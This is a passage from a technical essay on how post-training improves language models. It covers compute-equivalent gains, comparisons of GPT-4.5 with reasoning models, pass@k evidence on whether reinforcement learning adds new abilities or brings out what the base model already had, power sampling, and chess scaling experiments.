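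FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, has 100 tasks, so SWE-2's lead is about six tasks. That lead could be due to chance if the two models tend to solve different tasks, but it is less likely that all four scores rose by chance.

RadixArk used only about 1,200 tasks, each a long job made of several connected problems. The developers ran Qwen3.8-27B on every task, then redesigned the tasks to expose its mistakes and adjusted the difficulty so that the model sometimes succeeded. Training took 18 days on 144 H200 chips, of which 128 ran the agent and 16 updated the model. That comes to 63,000 GPU-hours, less than half of the 147,000 that DeepSeek-AI used for R1.

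The run trained on about 16,800 tokens a second, or roughly 26 billion in all. By the 6ND rule, that is

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (2.6 × 10^10) ≈ 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP,

about 0.13% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. The true figure is higher, because this leaves out generation and attention, and attention is costly in sessions of up to a million tokens.

Both projects show that the released models could still improve without a new base. Both started from post-trained models, so their results don't measure the effect of post-training as a whole. The models may have had more room to improve than these figures suggest, since neither project established that further training would stop helping.

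Similar gains in points can represent very different proportional reductions in failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 failed 7.2% of the tasks, compared with 11.7% for K3, a reduction of nearly 40%. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, the failure rate fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, a reduction of about 7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, about 31 points above SWE-2. That gap may come from K3's base or from better post-training at OpenAI, but we can't tell which from these scores.

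### Which tasks move most

Models built on the same base differ most on multi-step tasks with results that software can check, provided the starting score leaves room for improvement. In the Olmo and Qwen comparisons, reasoning changed ZebraLogic scores by 9 to 60 points and MMLU scores by only 1 to 9. Among the seven agents related to Qwen3-32B, MedAgentBench scores differed by up to 56 points.

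A model with a lot of room to improve on a benchmark doesn't always improve much. DaisyRose was missing two thirds of the marks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but its score rose by only 0.4 points after training. The training consisted of long agent tasks, which may have added little of the knowledge these questions require.

A single number is a misleading way to describe the difference between two models built on the same base. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 29 points higher than Instruct on LiveCodeBench and 6 points lower on safety. An average would hide both differences and would change with the choice of tests.

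Developers face the same problem when they choose which version to release. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes more than 100 models that the open research project Marin post-trained from one base, Snowball. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models that combined supervised tuning, reinforcement learning, a form of preference tuning and weight merging. Each generation was better overall, but most versions did worse than before on some benchmarks.

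## Converting a gain into an equivalent amount of pretraining

Ten points on MMLU and ten points on AIME are different amounts of progress, so scores alone don't show how large the gap is between two models built on the same base. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it. If the gain is 5, the enhanced model does as well as an unenhanced model trained with five times the compute.

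### How the calculation works

The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C and no enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and then enhanced.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the enhancement would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

All the models should have the best balance of size and data for their compute, since a badly balanced model wastes some of it.

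To estimate C′, a tester takes several models from one family, none of them enhanced, and fits a curve to their scores. Over part of the range, scores often rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

p = a + b × log₁₀ C,

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If the enhancement adds Δ points, then

a + b × log₁₀ C′ = a + b × log₁₀ C + Δ,

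and so

C′/C = 10^(Δ/b).

Suppose scores rise 8 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and post-training adds 12 points. That gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(12/8) = 10^1.5, or about 32. If the base model took as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3's, the developer would have needed about 10^26 FLOP to get the same 12 points from pretraining alone.

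Small errors in Δ and b change the gain a lot because both are in the exponent. If the true slope were 6 points instead of 8, the gain would be 100, and if it were 10, the gain would be 16. A standard error of 3 points in the measured improvement, which is easily possible on a small test, multiplies or divides the gain by 2.4.

When there are too few models to fit a curve, comparing one pair can still give a lower bound on the gain. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, chose the best. Together they beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which took about 26 times as much compute to train. The verifier's gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

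The two methods can give very different estimates, as the PaLM results for chain-of-thought prompting show. On GSM8K, PaLM 62B with worked examples beat PaLM 540B without them. Google trained both models on the same number of tokens, so the gain was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of at least 540/62, or about 9. The second method uses the two models' scores without worked examples, which were 9.6% and 17.9%. A line through those scores rises 8.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The prompt added 20.3 points to the smaller model's score, which gives a factor of 10^(20.3/8.8), or about 200. This estimate assumes that the line continues far beyond the largest PaLM model, and nobody has checked that.

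### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues collected published results rather than running their own experiments. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds: tools, such as a web browser; prompting; scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps or runs it as an agent; solution choice, which is picking among several attempts; and data, which is better material for further training. The table gives a selection. Training cost is relative to the original training, and inference cost is relative to running the model normally.

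| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| LATS agent | Scaffolding | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80× |
| Verifier | Solution choice | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
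| Minerva (cleaned scientific text) | Data | about 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | 1× |
| Orca (a larger model's explanations) | Data | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |
| InstructGPT | Data | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the estimated gains were equivalent to more than 5 times the pretraining compute, and many to more than 20 times. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. Only some of these cases resemble a comparison between models built on the same base, because prompting and scaffolding don't change the model's weights. Minerva's training is closer to mid-training than to post-training, since Google continued training PaLM on 118 gigabytes of papers and web pages with the formulas intact.

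Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and their recalculation of the gain from chain of thought supports that caution. Their first estimate used PaLM 540B, which had too little training data for its size. With more data, it would have scored higher, and the smaller model's advantage from prompting would have looked smaller. When they repeated the calculation with newer models that were probably better balanced, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. Part of the drop is because these tests were less mathematical.

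Other choices push the figures up. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues then usually kept the pair of models that showed the largest gain on each test. For Orca and Toolformer, they had to compare models from different families, so those figures also reflect differences in architecture and pretraining data.

The InstructGPT figure of 3,900 is the least convincing. It multiplies a 30-fold gain from supervised tuning by a 130-fold gain from reinforcement learning, although the largest model compared was only about 130 times the size of the smallest. It also relies on raters' preference for the model's outputs, which the reinforcement learning was designed to increase. The survey supports the general claim, that enhancements that take little compute can be worth several times the pretraining compute on suitable tests, better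 than it supports any number in the table.

### Epoch AI's tenfold estimate

Epoch AI's claim that reasoning methods reduce the pretraining needed for a given performance by about ten times appears to rest on its August 2025 analysis, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, using three tests: GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and a mock version of AIME. It then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by its estimate of the pretraining compute for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

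On GPQA Diamond, this gave a gain of about 9 for o1 at its high setting. Across other tests and pairs of models, the results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, which is very little for a tenfold gain. In remarks quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes multipliers of about 1.2 as frequent, 2 as occasional and 10 as rare.

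The paired models may not share a base. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch AI made a similar estimate for Anthropic by treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet as an "upgraded version". The gain was again around 10, though with the largest thinking budget it was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

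Comparing the Claude models also gives a rough split of the gain between training and inference compute, because users can switch off 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking. Epoch AI found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean a factor of roughly 3.2 from each. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. At matched token budgets, the factor from reasoning training alone was probably less than 3.2.

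The estimate may also be too low because the curve attributes all of the improvement in OpenAI's later GPT models to compute, when those models also had better algorithms. This overstates the effect of compute on scores, so a given gain converts into too little compute.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would be a better pair, because DeepSeek-AI has confirmed their common base. They are the best-documented pair of siblings, but there is no reliable estimate of their compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI had too few earlier DeepSeek models to fit a curve. Epoch AI also notes that V3 had learned from an R1 model built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, so V3 can't serve as the model without the enhancement.

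### GPT-4.5 against the reasoning models

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a direct test of spending the compute on pretraining instead. OpenAI called it its largest model and gave it no reasoning training. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a researcher with early access, who put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gives a similar outside estimate and notes that OpenAI released no numbers.

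The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting. The last column is a rough estimate of the multiple of GPT-4o's pretraining compute needed to match o3-mini, assuming GPT-4.5 had ten times as much as GPT-4o. On AIME, for instance, the tenfold increase added 27.4 points and o3-mini scored 78.0 points above GPT-4o, so the multiple is 10^(78.0/27.4), or about 700.

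| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Multiple to match o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 700 |
| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 29 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 | 14,000 |
| MMMLU | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 0.05 |

GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, and on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. It also answered 62.5% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, against 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports 78% for GPT-4.5 and 55% for o1.

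The multiples shouldn't be taken literally. Each depends on a line through two points, OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's compute, and GPT-4.5 had newer post-training as well as more pretraining. o3-mini also isn't known to share a base with GPT-4o. But with the same three models and compute assumption, the multiple ranges from a twentieth to 14,000 depending only on the test.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was no longer the best use of compute because o1 outperformed GPT-4.5 on most problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). The mathematics and science scores support his argument, but they don't show that reasoning training can replace pretraining, since GPT-4.5, the larger model, knew far more facts. OpenAI described the two as complementary and expected models like GPT-4.5 to be stronger foundations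 for reasoning.

### GPT-2 and a newer model's solutions

A much older base can also gain from newer data. In June 2026, Hugh Zhang trained GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, on worked solutions written by a newer model. GPT-2 then reached 24% on GSM8K, close to the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model that was pretrained with more than 100 times as much compute.

That corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 100. But the GPT-3 model had been fine-tuned too, so the figure compares two kinds of tuning rather than tuning with no tuning. GPT-2's compute also excludes the training of the newer model. Including it would almost certainly push GPT-2's total above GPT-3's, since training a model that writes good solutions takes far more compute than training GPT-2 did.

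The base was fixed years before the data existed, and the experiment still shows that the best score anyone had got from GPT-2 in 2019 was a poor guide to what its weights could support. But it covers only one kind of problem. A GPT-2 that does school arithmetic about as well as GPT-3 hasn't caught up in translation, general knowledge or anything else that 100 times the pretraining would have improved.

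### Where the conversion fails

A large gain can mean that an enhancement worked well or that extra pretraining barely raised scores on the test. In the table above, GPT-4.5 scored only 7.3 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, so o3-mini's 30-point lead converts to a factor of 14,000. In the survey, a straight-line fit gave Minerva's extra training a gain of 1,700 on MATH and 5 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high and concluded that a straight line probably didn't describe how the scores grew.

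The conversion can make an improvement look like a loss when a larger ordinary model does worse than a smaller one. On Aqua, a set of algebra problems, a 175-billion-parameter model scored below one with 52 billion parameters, so the fitted line sloped downwards. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score, but the formula gave it a gain of 0.05, equivalent to cutting pretraining to a twentieth.

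Scores near 100% cause a similar problem, because every curve has to flatten there. An S-shaped curve handles this by fitting the log-odds of the score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + k × log₁₀ C.

Raising a test score from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by 0.41, while going from 88% to 98% increases the log-odds by 1.90. Both gains are ten points, but if the first is equivalent to tripling pretraining compute, the second is equivalent to multiplying it by about 170. A one-point error in a score near the top of the scale can therefore change the compute estimate by a large factor.

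The gain also depends on the size of the base, because the enhanced and ordinary curves are often not parallel. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a well-measured example from pretraining. Switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth a 6.3-fold increase in compute at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold increase at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that figure is based on tiny experiments.

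When the curves aren't parallel, the size of the gain depends on how it is defined. Davidson and colleagues define it as the extra compute that an ordinary model would need to catch up, but note that it could equally be defined as the reduction in compute that the enhancement allows for a fixed score. The two definitions give very different results for PaLM 540B. Worked examples raised its GSM8K score by 39 points, which at 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to about 26,000 times as much compute. Judging by the scores of the 8B and 62B models, a PaLM model given worked examples would need about 24 billion parameters to match the 17.9% that the 540B model scored without them, which reduces compute by a factor of only about 23.

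Epoch AI's tenfold figure for reasoning comes from calculating how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, but Epoch AI described it as a tenfold reduction in pretraining for the same performance. The increase and the reduction are equivalent only if reasoning training helps small and large bases equally. If it helps large ones more, as chain-of-thought prompting did, a developer who cut pretraining tenfold would end up with a weaker model than expected.

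Even at a single model size, the gain varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, so the gain on them is close to 1. These included a creative writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Reasoning can also help on tasks that are hard to check. For example, o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers. But most benchmark questions have checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates how much reasoning training helps with other work.

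Multiplying the gains of several enhancements is also unreliable. If each one shifted the curve independently, a prompt with a gain of 9 and a verifier with a gain of 26 would have a combined gain of 234. But both help the model avoid errors in its working, and the verifier can't catch errors that the prompt has already prevented. Minerva is one of the few cases with figures for a single enhancement and a combination. Adding a majority vote raised its gain on GSM8K from 5 to 6, and on MMLU's science questions from 5 to 12. On MATH it raised the gain from 1,700 to 1.2 million, mostly because the line relating scores to pretraining compute is so flat. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when enhancements target the same task, but they had too little data to test this.

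No value of C′ exists for tasks that depend on running a program or looking up a web page, because a language model without tools can't do either, however much text it has learned from. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most agents and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead.

Competition mathematics is a less absolute case. GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored less than half of what R1 scored on AIME 2024. More pretraining might eventually have closed the gap, but any estimate of how much would be a guess, because nobody has built those models.

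Some of those models couldn't be trained on the text that exists. A compute-optimal developer increases model size and training data by about the same factor, so 1,000 times the compute requires about 32 times as many tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be around 470 trillion tokens. Epoch AI warns that very large equivalents are fictional for this reason, and that filling the shortage with synthetic data would probably change the curve.

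## Whether post-training adds ability or brings out what the base had

A compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement but doesn't identify its source. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that its base couldn't, or it might make the model reliable at problems that the base already solved sometimes. The difference matters to anyone who uses pretraining compute as a guide to capability. If post-training mostly brings out what the base has, pretraining compute is still a guide to what models built on that base can become, though it can't distinguish between them. If post-training keeps adding new abilities, the base's compute sets no useful limit on what those models can do.

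### Pass@k

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a test allowed only one attempt, the same problem would seem far beyond the model's ability.

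Testers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With one correct attempt in ten, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%. A model's score on a whole test is the average over the questions.

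One model can lead at k = 1 and another at k = 100. Suppose that on each attempt, a trained model has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 questions in a 100-question test and no chance on the other 40, while its base has a 10% chance on each of 80 questions and no chance on the other 20. The trained model leads 54% to 8% with one attempt per question, but the base leads 80% to 60% with 100 attempts. At high k, the score is close to the share of questions the model can solve at all.

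### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base and three sizes of Qwen2.5 base with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts per question, and each base got the same prompt as its trained version, with no solved examples. The trained models scored higher on all six mathematics tests when given one attempt, but the bases overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

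The researchers also followed one training run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 of the problems and kept 821 for testing. The table gives percentage scores.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
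| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on the test problems, while pass@256 fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. Most of that fall came after step 150, when pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the test problems. At 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Repeating a small training set may therefore have caused some of the fall in pass@256, and a run with more varied problems might show a smaller one.

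The trained models solved few problems that their starting models never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, an instruction-tuned Qwen model solved 23, and its trained version solved 20, including one that the instruction-tuned model had not solved.

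By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base at every number of attempts. This result is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base's own most likely solutions. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. The perplexity evidence is limited, though, because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

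### Lucky guesses and the number of attempts

A model that makes a thousand attempts at a problem can get it right by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses will include the right answer about 64% of the time (1 − 0.999^1024).

To address this problem, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the base could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that each model had solved. The base had at least one valid solution in five of six clear cases, and the trained model had valid solutions in four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base and 23 of 25 for the trained model.

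One of the base model's solutions, printed as correct, shows how difficult such checks are. The question gives the numbers of residents of a town who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The base model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then wrote 805 for a sum that comes to 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the working.

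The base models also catch up on programming problems. Guessing can't explain those results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Lucky guesses are therefore probably not the main reason that the base models catch up.

Whether a post-trained model stays ahead of its base can depend on how many attempts each gets per problem. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a lasting lead over their bases, and takes this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But the comparison stops at 16 attempts. A base that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a chance of over 99% in 256. The bases in that study might have caught up with more attempts.

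Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that an ability is "in the base" is therefore meaningful only with a limit on k, the number of attempts. A reasonable limit depends on the task. If software can check the answers, a developer can generate hundreds of attempts and keep one that works, but one good answer among a thousand is no use when nothing can identify it.

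The distinction is even less clear for tasks with many steps. A model that chooses the right action half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time. The base model could easily find each step, but it would not have completed the whole task in any realistic number of attempts. Reinforcement learning that only strengthens existing steps can therefore make new tasks possible, and single-answer mathematics tests are a poor way to detect this.

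The training runs were also small. The Omni-MATH run included about 460,000 attempts, while R1-Zero's included more than 5 million. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would eventually pass the base. Their results are strong evidence about short runs on mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence about 2026 models whose developers use a large share of their compute for post-training.

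### Sampling differently from the base

If reinforcement learning only makes a base's best solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling should achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It aims to produce each whole solution x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the solution's probability under the base and α is 4. A solution that is twice as probable as another under the base becomes 2^4 = 16 times as likely to appear.

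Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the first step by 0.4² = 0.16 and the second by 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling weights them by 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first, which leads to the most probable solution.

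Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible solutions, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point and rewrites the text from there. The procedure accepts the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]),

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. After ten such proposals, the model writes the next 192 tokens. The procedure never learns whether an answer is correct.

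The table gives percentage scores with one final answer per question. The reinforcement-learning versions trained on problems from MATH.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
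| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on MATH-500 for both Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval. Lowering the temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19 points, compared with 29 from reinforcement learning. With more attempts, power sampling did better than the trained model and eventually matched the base model, so it didn't narrow the range of problems solved.

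There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, and a search for the base's most probable text would also find memorised solutions. Phi was already instruction-tuned, and reinforcement learning barely raised its MATH-500 score and lowered its HumanEval score, so reinforcement learning was easy to beat on that model. The two Qwen models also have identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

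Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With the same inference compute, the trained model could answer each question eight or nine times, and the most common answer could be used. The experiment also involved only short reasoning, with answers to MATH-500 averaging under 700 tokens with either method. It shows that sampling can recover most of the gain from a short course of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that sampling from DeepSeek-V3's base could match R1.

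Research on models' internals mostly supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which base models already had internal patterns for backtracking, and in which a very small set of added parameters was enough to bring out reasoning. In one analysis it cites, supervised tuning and distillation produced many new attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) devoted to reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer. However, finding these parts in a base model doesn't show that it could ever have combined them into a solution.

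### Longer training and combined skills

The main evidence against pure elicitation comes from longer training and from tasks that require a model to combine skills. Hu and colleagues cite a study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues, in which trained models found solutions that their bases didn't produce. Length plausibly matters because, in a theoretical analysis that the survey describes, training first reinforces the good options that the model already samples often. Once those level off, the model begins to sample better options that started with a low probability. A short run would stop during the first phase and look like pure sharpening.

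*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can learn to combine skills. A model is first trained with ordinary next-token prediction on individual functions that transform strings of text. It then has to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another. The functions are artificial, so the model can't have seen the combinations in its pretraining data.

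In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on single functions made a model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. When the training included simple combinations, the model learned to handle more complex ones. This skill carried over to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic operations. They argue that earlier pass@k studies found no new ability because they used tasks on which the base already had a decent pass@k.

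Other studies also find that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but that the models mostly failed at problems that needed two of those skills together. On problems that needed an entirely new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds the same gap between separate and combined skills, and reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

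Training on combinations seems to generalise. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. But these are average scores, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains with enough attempts.

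*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can make 24 as (3 × 7) + (5 − 2), a balanced structure that joins two separate halves, or as ((3 × 7) + 5) − 2, a chain in which each step needs the one before. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on and used structures that weren't in their training. They learned balanced structures before deep chains and remained unreliable on some deep structures, differences that a pass@k score would not have shown.

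Researchers disagree about whether a model must have seen any examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. If its supervised tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

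A likely explanation is that the method works only if the model occasionally succeeds, so the outcome depends on whether the starting model ever combines the parts by chance. But this is a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and models.

The best evidence for reconciling the two sides comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained copies with reinforcement learning on problems from different difficulty ranges and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted a solution only if every step was correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

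On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42% on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, where the base scored near zero. The gain shrank when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

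Both sides can therefore be right about the tasks they studied. Common mathematics and programming tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, so a base has some chance of answering most of the questions correctly, and reinforcement learning mainly raises that chance. On less familiar problems just beyond the base's reach, reinforcement learning can train the model to build longer solutions from parts it already knows. The evidence for this second effect comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks. It is enough to reject the claim that a base's pass@k is a fixed ceiling, but not to estimate how far a large model could exceed it.

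### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

None of these studies measures how much a better base improves the final model. That requires training models with many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would be very expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (July 2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because small models can play it reasonably well and software can check every move.

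They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human chess games from the website Lichess. The games totaled 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move. Supervised tuning on puzzles then taught the models to write out several possible lines of play before choosing one. A pretrained model had proposed the lines in the training examples, and a checker such as a chess engine had picked the best. In reinforcement learning, a model got a reward of 1 if all its moves matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

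In the main experiment, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to models of four of these sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). For each size, they started from models with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. They tested the resulting models on separate puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

They summarised the 36 runs in a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

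R is the pass@1 score on puzzles of the third and fourth levels. L is the pretraining loss on human games held back from training, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference amount of compute, which the researchers set at 10^20 FLOP.

The first term, f(L), is the expected score after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, where the second term is zero. The fitted curve is

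f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × exp(−12.85 × L).

It gives about 24% for a loss of 0.50 and 43% for a loss of 0.45, so a small improvement in the base makes a large difference later.

The second term gives the effect of using more or less reinforcement learning. The slope g(N, T) is the number of points that each tenfold increase in that compute adds, and it has the form

g(N, T) = u + v × log₁₀ T + w × log₁₀ N,

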